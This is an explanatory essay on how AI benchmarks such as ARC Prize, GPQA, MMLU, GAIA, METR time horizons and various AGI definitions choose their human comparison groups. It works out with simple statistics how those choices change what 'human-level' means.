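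The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

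The Provider Adapter harness gives a better idea of how Astra compares with people because it lets Astra keep its train of thought from move to move, as they do. In one run with it, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Kamradt described this as "effectively reaching human parity", which understates the result if Astra is compared with everyone who tried the games. The baseline is set by the typical person who finished a level, and on a hard level most players did worse than that. Astra is almost certainly better at these games than the typical participant in the San Francisco trials.

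It is also much more expensive. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The efficiency score counts only moves, so it doesn't reflect these costs.

ARC Prize is now considering what its next test should measure, and mentions open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Most people have never done AI research, let alone improved a leading model. A test of recursive self-improvement could show whether AI had become better than its developers at developing AI, but ARC Prize would have to give up its premise that the tasks should be easy for people.

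## How human comparison groups are chosen for exams and work tasks

ARC Prize could test its puzzles on members of the public because the puzzles require no special knowledge. Most exams and work tasks do, so their designers must decide how much the human participants should know. On one well-known exam, the human score is 34.5 or 89.8 percent, depending on that choice.

### Experts and everyone else

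GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent leaving out mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, although they had full web access and took more than half an hour on average.

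MMLU is broader, with 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 percent. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent. For questions from real exams with published results, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is about 87 percent for the US medical licensing exams, and for the rest they made an educated guess.

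Both tests offer four answers to each question, so guessing alone earns about 25 percent. Someone who knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives a better idea of how much each group knew:

| Test and group | Score | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, experts in the field | 65% | 53% |
| GPQA, skilled people from other fields | 34% | 12% |
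| MMLU, estimated experts | 89.8% | 86% |
| MMLU, crowd workers | 34.5% | 13% |

Neither expert score describes one person taking the whole test. If GPQA had equal numbers of questions in its three sciences, a physicist who scored 65 percent in physics and 34 percent in the other two would average about 44 percent. Someone would have to match top candidates in medicine, law, accounting and dozens of other subjects to reach 89.8 percent on MMLU.

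When AI overtook people also depends on which people it is compared with. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU in 2020, well above the crowd workers' score. Leading models passed the estimated expert score about four years later.

Most AI companies now report scores on Diamond, a part of GPQA with 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Those two experts therefore have a perfect score on it, which is as poor a guide to other experts' scores as ARC Prize's "100 percent" is to other players' scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for experts in the field at about 70 percent. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out, and Google reported 91.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

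Neither test has a baseline for the average adult. The crowd workers come closest, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people recruited on such websites may be unusually comfortable with technology, and some may not have tried hard. Still, the crowd workers knew the answer to about one question in eight, which is so far below any reasonable pass mark that a better sample would probably fail too.

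### Who scored 92 percent on GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, uses questions that are tedious but need little expertise. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. They write that AGI depends on a system being as robust as "the average human" on such questions, and report that humans scored 92 percent and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent.

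That score came from paid annotators in the United States, all listed as having a degree: 61 percent a bachelor's, 26 percent a master's and 17 percent a PhD (the figures add up to slightly more than 100). Fewer than four in ten American adults have a bachelor's degree, and only about 2 percent have a doctorate. Mialon and colleagues don't say how many annotators there were, but the percentages they give for age, sex and education all fit a group of 23.

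The question checks also raised the human score. Two new annotators tried each of 623 draft questions. A question counted as valid if both gave the answer of the question's author, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. The 92 percent covers only valid questions, so at least one of the two annotators was right on each question and the score could not have fallen below 50 percent. This sensibly removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes any clear question that both annotators got wrong.

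The annotators' scores fell only from 94 percent on the easiest level to 87 percent on the hardest, where questions took nearly 18 minutes on average. This is good evidence that careful graduates can do these tasks, but it doesn't show that most adults can.

AI has come much closer to the annotators since 2023. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on GAIA's public questions, and Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 64.8 percent. That model came out in May 2025, so the figure is too old to show how today's models compare with the annotators.

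### An exam that no one person could pass

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Its nearly 1,000 contributors were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew.

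Nobody has measured what share of people could answer any part of the exam. Phan and colleagues' main results list eight models and no humans. The share must be tiny for the narrowest questions. If 8,000 people worldwide could answer the question about Hebrew, that would be one person in a million.

A rough calculation suggests that anyone working unaided is unlikely to reach 50 percent on the whole exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, so guessing would earn at most 5 percent. Mathematics makes up 45 percent of a text-only version, according to *ReThinker* (2026). A mathematician who could answer a fifth of the mathematics questions and nothing else would get 9 percent before guessing.

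*ReThinker* also says that human experts average over 90 percent. That could at most be true of specialists answering questions in their own narrow fields. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with the audit by Phan and colleagues, who estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4 percent of the public questions.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4 percent on the text-only questions. Scimex's *AIs fail 'Humanity’s Last Exam' on the cutting edge of human knowledge* reports a top score of 25.3 percent, by GPT-5, and Google later reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Each of these scores is probably higher than any individual human would get, but it is far below what the exam's contributors could score together. Dan Hendrycks, one of the exam's senior authors, later excluded such pooled expertise from his own definition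 of AGI.

Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would not alone suggest AGI, because the exam tests closed questions rather than open-ended research. University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls it "fundamentally misleading" to benchmark AI with tests of human ability. That criticism is too strong if the aim is to find out whether a model can answer such questions, but it is a fair warning against expecting the score to predict other abilities, as a person's exam results often do.

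### Baselines taken from work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid people with experience in these fields to do many of the tasks, then recorded how often AI systems succeeded at tasks of different lengths. The chance that a system completes a task that takes a person time *t* is modelled as

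1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is called the system's 50 percent time horizon. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR's human times, like ARC Prize's baselines, come only from successful attempts. Suppose five engineers try a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and two give up. METR would average the three times by multiplying them and taking the cube root, which gives 3 hours. But the median of the five engineers is the one who took 4.5 hours, because the two who gave up rank below everyone who finished. Leaving out failures therefore makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, which makes AI's time horizon look shorter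 too.

METR's choice to use participants who usually didn't know the project a task belonged to has the opposite effect. On a small set of real tasks, METR found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that counts as five hours of work could therefore take a maintainer less than an hour, so a system with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily do five hours of an experienced employee's work.

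Time horizons provide almost no information about the average person, who could not finish most of these tasks in any amount of time. Someone who can't program has no completion time to include in the calculation.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers many more kinds of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs and produced the finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared this work with a model's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

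Counting ties with wins makes it easier to reach 50 percent. A model that won 35 percent of comparisons, tied 20 percent and lost 45 percent would score 55 percent, even though graders preferred the human more often. This matters little at 83 percent, since a model with that score lost only 17 percent of comparisons.

GDPval sets a demanding standard in each of its 44 occupations, and no one person could meet it in all of them. The same is true of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Most adults would lose nearly every comparison outside their own line of work, so a high score means that a model does these tasks much better than the average person. However, each task comes with full instructions and requires a single piece of work, while keeping a job also involves working out what needs doing and dealing with the consequences.

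### Common faults and fair conditions

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that compared people with AI models. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list the main faults as small groups chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no indication of how uncertain the human score was.

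Small comparison groups leave more uncertainty in the human average than many charts show. If ten people average 70 percent on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 points either way. A model's score of 75 percent is therefore not enough to conclude that it beat the average of the population those ten people came from. Giving each person more questions narrows the interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which ten people took part.

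In their checklist, Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers define the population they want to compare with models, then recruit enough people to represent it. They also recommend giving people and models the same questions and comparable instructions, reporting uncertainty, and publishing enough detail for others to check the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, covers much the same information, including participants' qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. GAIA's paper gives its annotators' education but not their number, so it would meet only part of either standard.

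Giving people and machines the same test can be unfair. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what someone does on a test from what they are able to do. A person who can't read small print may fail a logic exam printed that way without being bad at logic. Firestone suggests limiting machines in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways machines are, or adapting the task to each.

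One of his examples concerns images that look like random patterns to people but that a vision program labels with high confidence as, say, an armadillo. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say that the image showed nothing, so their different answers don't prove that the program processes images entirely differently from people. When researchers limited people to the program's labels, people picked the program's answer more often than chance would predict.

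People and models can also have different tools in exams. GPQA's non-experts could search the web, while companies often report models' scores without web access. GAIA's annotators had a browser, but the researchers had to pick GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question. Whether the conditions should match depends on the purpose of the comparison, as in Morris and colleagues' self-driving car example.

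### What adults in general can do

All the baselines so far come from volunteers or selected professionals. DeepMind's proposed sample of adults with at least upper secondary education would be more representative, but the OECD already tests a broader one through its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which draws random samples of people aged 16 to 65. The latest round tested about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies, mostly in 2022 and 2023.

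The survey covers literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the method isn't obvious and the situation may change. These are the averages for OECD countries, with the middle column found by subtraction:

| Skill | Level 1 or below | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 26% | 62% | 12% |
| Numeracy | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| Adaptive problem solving | 29% | 66% | 5% |

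Adults at Level 1 in literacy can understand short texts and lists when the information they need is clearly marked, while those at Levels 4 and 5 can make sense of long, dense texts. A person in the middle of a level gets a typical question at that level right about two-thirds of the time.

These results make it doubtful that adults in general would score 92 percent on GAIA. Its harder questions require finding facts on several websites and combining them exactly, and about a quarter of adults have trouble with much simpler texts. PIAAC also lets us compare a claim about AI with a human pass rate. For example, a system that reads at Level 4 does something that 12 percent of adults in these countries can do.

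The OECD has used the survey to track AI since 2016, by asking computer scientists which questions AI could answer. In a 2023 report, based mainly on judgments from 2021, the experts thought AI could answer about 80 percent of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions. They expected it to answer nearly all of both by 2026. These were opinions from before ChatGPT, not test results, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The method would still work if someone gave current models the real questions.

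PIAAC can't supply a baseline for AGI on its own, because it tests three skills, leaves out people over 65 and doesn't measure how well someone learns a new job.

### A scale based on everyone alive

Romero and colleagues want a scale that covers many abilities and refers to the whole world. They define the difficulty of a question as

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and *B* is the number by which that share is divided at each step up the scale. Suppose 1 percent of people would succeed and *B* is 10. Then *L* = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that half of all people can answer is at about 0.3. Level 5 means one person in 100,000, or roughly 80,000 people worldwide.

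On such a scale, "human level" can be a different number for each ability. A system could be at level 4 for scientific knowledge and level 1 for understanding other people's intentions, and each level would imply what share of people could do as well.

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's people, so *p* has to be estimated from other data. Romero and colleagues start with tests that report how many people answered each question correctly. These include PISA and TIMSS (international tests of schoolchildren), an online reasoning test called ICAR, and a short test from the UK Biobank health study. They then ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do.

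For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating a man's step length to his steps per minute and asks for his walking speed. Nineteen percent of the 15-year-olds who took the test got it right. The language model receives the question, that percentage and a description of the students. It then has to estimate what percentage of the world's population in 2025 would get it right, considering age, access to education, forgetting, health and similar factors. Many adults never studied algebra or have forgotten it, which should lower the figure, but others have had more schooling than a 15-year-old.

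Checking that estimate would require a sample that doesn't exist, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on ICAR and TIMSS data, where they knew the answer. They gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or a single country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. They also tried 27 wordings of each request.

On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's own results, so the subgroup's results were a better guide to which questions were relatively hard.

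Romero and colleagues suggest that TIMSS is harder because its content and countries are more varied, and they expect better models to close the gap, but the world varies more than TIMSS does. About three-quarters of the people in the original ICAR sample were in the United States, most were students, and their average age was 26. Extrapolating from part of that group to the whole is a much smaller step than extrapolating from the group to elderly farmers in rural India. The task was also easier because the subgroup was part of the total it was used to predict.

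Language models are trained mostly on Western and English-language text, and Romero and colleagues found that errors grew with cultural distance. The training data may also include some of these public tests and their published results. If so, the models could do well on the validation from memorized answers and still do badly where no results exist.

Another problem with the scale is that a step doesn't mean the same thing for every ability. A language model first rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, using written descriptions of the levels. Romero and colleagues then compare these ratings with the estimated success rates to find *B* for each ability. *B* is about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. At level 2, about 4 percent of people would therefore succeed on a knowledge question, but only 0.1 percent on a long task. For verbal comprehension,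 *B* is close to 1, so a higher rating hardly changes the share of people who succeed. The level descriptions would need rewriting before anyone could compare a system's scores across abilities.

Even with perfect data, the whole world would be an odd comparison group for AGI. It includes babies and people with severe dementia, and about a quarter of it is under 15. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated people. They reply that the world population only sets the units, much as the size of the Earth was once used to define the metre, and that any narrower group can then be placed on the scale.

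That works only if the estimates of *p* are roughly right. PIAAC would be a harder check than ICAR or TIMSS, because it tested random samples of adults in 31 countries and economies. Researchers could give a language model the results from a few of these countries and economies and see how well it predicts the rest.

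## How many people would pass a test of many abilities at once

When AGI is defined by a list of abilities, one system must have all of them. Hendrycks et al. and DeepMind have each published such a list. Separate baselines for each ability can't show how many people would have them all.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues based *A Definition of AGI* on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. Psychologists developed the model by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list of digits, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests for people now follow it.

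The battery has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 percent counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
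| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The three memory domains account for 22 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost. In one storage task, the system learns about several fictional people, has 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and must then say in a new session which person is the botanist.

The list leaves out smell, touch and physical coordination. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) says that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. However, the speed domain gives points for fast reactions and moving a mouse pointer quickly.

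*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that taking the domains from an existing theory prevents a system from passing by doing well on a convenient selection. But adapting the tests to machines and choosing the weights still required new decisions. In people, for example, scores on reasoning puzzles predict scores on other tests well, which could justify giving the puzzles extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weren't sure that the same holds for AI, so they gave every domain equal weight.

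The battery describes tasks and gives examples instead of providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the answers, so two graders may give the same model different totals. Many of the pass marks come from existing exams and benchmarks. A system can earn its science points with top scores on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. A score of 4 out of 6 on the prompts of a graduate admissions test is enough for essay writing.

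In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 percent. The storage tests ban external tools, so its memory score would depend partly on whether the grader counted a harness that saves notes as one.

### What a person would need for 100 percent

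The paper reports no results from people who took the whole battery, so the percentile of a 57-point score is unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree. That is a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests.

The induction test alone rules out most people. It uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Full marks require a score at or above the 90th percentile, which only about one in ten people in the comparison population can reach.

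The general knowledge requirement is demanding too. To meet it through Advanced Placement exams, someone would need the top score in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the top score often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher, and that is among students who chose to take the exam.

Some tasks are a poor fit for people. Visual generation is worth three points, and full marks require producing short videos, for example of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture. One memory task requires recalling at least 90 percent of a set of 10 to 20 words after two days. Many people would lose points on memory storage, but GPT-5's zero there still shows a real weakness, because most people can remember the gist of a film for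 two days.

### How the pass rate shrinks

If people must pass every part of a test, the share who pass the whole test can't exceed the share who pass the hardest part. If 10 percent of people pass the induction part, at most 10 percent can pass the whole test, however easy the other parts are. The actual share depends on how much the groups who pass each part overlap.

Suppose a test covers ten abilities and requires a score above the median in each. If the abilities were independent, meaning that a person's score in one didn't help predict their score in another, about 0.1 percent of people (0.5¹⁰) would pass.

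In reality, people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, a standard finding in psychology that Fourati (2025) summarises in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. A simple model can show how much this raises the chance of passing all ten tests. In the model, each person has a shared component *G* that affects all ten abilities, and a separate component *E* for each one. All eleven numbers are independent draws from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, and each ability score is *G* + *E*. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5.

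A person is above the median in an ability when *G* + *E* is greater than zero, which means *E* is greater than −*G*. They are above all ten medians when −*G* is smaller than all ten values of *E*. Since −*G* and the ten *E*s are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that it is −*G* is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Many more people pass if each bar is lower. If 90 percent of people clear each bar and the abilities are independent, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, clear all ten. If the abilities have correlations of 0.5 with one another, about 60 percent do. In that case, a person whose shared component is *G* standard deviations above the mean clears any one bar with probability Φ(*G* + 1.81), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. Raising this probability to the tenth power and averaging over everyone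 gives the 60 percent.

The same method gives the results for other correlations. All of these are illustrations, not measurements of real people.

| Correlation between each pair of abilities | Above all ten medians | Clear ten bars that 90% of people clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 69% |

On standard intelligence tests, correlations between broad abilities mostly fall between about 0.3 and 0.7, so probably between 4 and 17 percent of people would score above the median on all ten abilities. The share could be lower in a sample limited to educated adults, because correlations usually shrink when a sample leaves out part of the range of abilities.

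Within its domains, the Hendrycks battery includes ten speed tests and six fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute. The passing mark on each is roughly the performance of an average or typical well-educated adult. If about half of such adults reach each mark, and scores on any two of the tests have a correlation of 0.5, about 6 percent (1 in 17) would reach all sixteen. Many of those would lose points on Raven's matrices or elsewhere.

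### DeepMind's three profiles

DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, divides cognition into ten faculties and has no total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but DeepMind recommends measuring it separately.

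Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for lacking robust comparisons with people. They plan to keep the tasks for people and AI systems private so that developers can't train on them, and to have an independent group check the results. For each faculty, the system's score would be its percentile in the human sample. They report no human results yet, and they say existing tests have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

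The paper describes three example profiles. The last column of the table below shows how many people would have each profile if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5.

| Profile | What DeepMind concludes about the system | Share of people with this profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median in at least one faculty | It has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations | 91% |
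| Above the median in all ten | It will probably do well in many real situations | 9% |
| At or above the 99th percentile in all ten | It can match almost anyone in the sample | About 1 in 100,000 |

The below-median profile sounds much worse than it is, because about nine in ten people would have it, including someone slightly below the median in attention and well above it in everything else. The conclusion would be more reasonable for a system far below the median in some faculty.

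DeepMind also says that a system above every median can match "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. A system only just above every median matches in all ten faculties only the people who are below all ten medians. By symmetry, they also make up about 9 percent of the sample. Another 9 percent are better than the system in all ten faculties. The remaining 82 percent are better than it at some things and worse at others, so it can't replace them without losing some ability.

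The statement would also be true of an overall average. If each person's ten scores were averaged with equal weight, about half the sample would score below the system. But DeepMind proposed profiles instead of a total to show strengths and weaknesses that an average hides.

Its claim about the 99th percentile is much safer. At most 1 percent of people can beat such a system in any one faculty, so at most 10 percent can beat it in at least one of the ten. It therefore matches at least 90 percent of people in everything, whatever the correlations are. (The paper's illustration of this profile shows an even stronger system, one that beats the best person in the sample in every faculty.)

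### Looking for the average airman

The US Air Force had a similar problem with clothes. Daniels (1952) explained in *The "Average Man"?* that engineers often designed for a person of average size. He took data on 4,063 flying personnel from a 1950 survey and chose ten measurements useful for designing clothing. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his measurement was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that usually covered the middle 25 to 30 percent of men. He then went through the measurements one at a time, removing the men who fell outside the range.

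The right-hand column shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been independent, calculated from Daniels's count of men in the average range for each measurement.

| Measurement added | Men remaining | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
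| Hip circumference | 12 | 2 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | Fewer than 1 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Crotch length | 0 | Fewer than 1 |

Because body measurements are correlated, more men remained than would have if the measurements were independent, but none was average on all ten. The strictest single range, for waist circumference, included 24 percent of the men, so the pass rate on the hardest part of a test can be far higher than the pass rate on the whole test. Daniels also checked 100 other measurements of one of the two men who had remained until the final step, and only 62 of those measurements fell in the middle 40 percent of the population.

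Daniels's result is compatible with some people beating the median in all ten abilities. A man could fail his test by being too tall, but a test of ten medians sets only a minimum for each ability, so people who are good at everything pass it. His result is still relevant to AGI, because an "average human" made from ten separate averages may not resemble any actual person.

### Metaculus's conditions

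For each of the two versions of AGI that Metaculus asks forecasters about, a single system has to meet four conditions:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on hard puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
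| Exam or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from instructions |

By definition, only about a quarter of the students who take the SAT, an American university admissions test, can reach the 75th percentile, so at most about a quarter of them could meet all four conditions for weakly general AI. If 90 percent could meet each of the other three and the conditions were independent, the share would be 0.25 × 0.9³, or about 18 percent. The Turing test could reduce the share much further, because people's success depends on the machine they compete against. Adults who left school long ago would probably do worse on the mathematics than these students.

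The conditions for general AI exclude practically everyone. Even the estimated expert score on MMLU, 89.8 percent, is slightly below the required average. The conditions also require the ability to program.

Metaculus needs conditions it can check, and it may well have chosen a good set for spotting an unusually capable machine. But no individual human could meet all the conditions in the general version, so a forecast for that version doesn't predict when AI will match a person.

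### Averages and weakest points

The Hendrycks total is an average of ten domain scores, but a system can reach 100 percent only with full marks in every domain. Each domain is worth at most 10 points, so ability beyond that level in one can't make up for points lost in another. Below 100 percent, averaging lets a system get a high score despite a serious gap.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent in total and still have a form of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Such a system might answer any accounting question correctly but be unable to keep a client's books, because it would forget what the client had told it the day before. The best argument for requiring a system to pass on every ability is that many real jobs need several abilities at once, and being excellent at one may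 not compensate for lacking another. Burnell and colleagues make a similar argument but say that researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

Fourati proposes a compromise between averaging and using the weakest score. If a system's scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the general formula is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak scores more weight. For a system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another, the result is 62.5 when *p* is 1, 50 when *p* approaches 0 and 40 when *p* is −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches 25, the lower score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 percent (its total in an earlier version of the data) to 24 percent. He doesn't use the lowest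 score alone because then progress would show up only when a system's worst domain improved.

The size of GPT-5's drop depends on which number replaces its zero for memory storage. A single zero would reduce some of these results to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With GPT-5's published scores, using a millionth of full marks gives a result of about 15 percent when *p* is 0, and using a hundredth gives 39 percent. Either replacement means almost no long-term memory, so we can learn little about what GPT-5 can do from the difference between the two results.

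Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on version 2 of ARC-AGI, which is closer to 24 percent than to the ordinary average. This is weak support, because the same percentage means different things on the two scales. The ARC trials also tested people, but nobody knows what people would score on Fourati's measure.

The case for averaging builds on Morris and colleagues' point that people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven. On the Hendrycks battery, a blind professor couldn't score above 86 percent, because she would lose all 10 points for visual processing and 4 more for visual working memory. On a strict reading, she would lack general intelligence because she can't see. Under DeepMind's more careful framework, a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. People also compensate for their weaknesses. Someone with a poor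 memory, for example, can keep a diary.

When a test requires people to pass every part, the pass rate also depends on how the designer divides up the abilities. If a designer split ten abilities into twenty and all the correlations stayed at 0.5, the share of people above the median on every ability would fall from 1/11 (9 percent) to 1/21 (5 percent), even though people's abilities hadn't changed. If the test used an average score instead, about half of people would be above the median whether it had ten parts or twenty.

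A designer can combine the two approaches by requiring a good average and a low minimum in each part. Metaculus does this with MMLU, although its minimum of 75 percent in every subject is far too high for people. If 99 percent of people could reach the minimum in each of ten abilities, at least 90 percent would reach all ten, however the abilities are correlated. A test with such low minimums would still fail a system with no long-term memory.

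## Whether the bar should be one that most people clear

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so if most of them would fail a test for AGI, the test must be measuring something else. This inclusion argument counts against many of the standards described so far. Nobody could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, and only about 9 percent of people would be above the median in all of ten moderately correlated abilities.

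Supporters of the argument blame much of the trouble on the phrase "anything a human can do," which sounds like ordinary ability but can also mean whatever any human can do, including Einstein's physics. Under the second reading, a machine needs genius to qualify. People can then call AGI "human-level" while saying it is far off because machines can't do things that almost no human can do.

Two imaginary cases help test this argument and the replies to it. One is an exam system, an AI that beats most people on every written exam but can't remember anything it learned the day before. The other is a kitchen manager who would fail those exams but has run a school kitchen for twelve years. She trains new staff, deals with suppliers and knows what to do when a freezer breaks down.

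If the inclusion argument is right, a good test of general intelligence must let people like the kitchen manager pass, but it doesn't follow that the exam system must pass too. Nearly everyone remembers some of what they learned yesterday, so a test could require this without excluding most people, even though the requirement may be hard for a machine to meet.

### Baby, weak and strong AGI

In 2025, one supporter of the argument suggested separate labels for different levels of ability. The last two columns show how these labels apply to the two cases, assuming that the exams include some unfamiliar problems.

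| Label | What it requires | Exam system | Kitchen manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solving new problems well within the human range, even if below average | Yes | Yes |
| Weak AGI | Human-level reasoning, though long-term memory, perception or continued learning may be missing | Yes | Probably |
| Strong AGI | Everything the average person can do on a computer | No | Doubtful |

A system that equals the best humans would count as weak superintelligence, and one that far exceeds them would count as strong superintelligence. By these labels, baby AGI had arrived by 2025, with either GPT-4 or one of the first models that reason at length before answering, and weak AGI was close.

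A strict reading of strong AGI conflicts with the inclusion argument because it would exclude most people. Hardly anyone is average or better at everything. If the kitchen manager has never used a spreadsheet, for example, she can't do everything the average person can do on a computer. Allowing a few failures would resolve the conflict.

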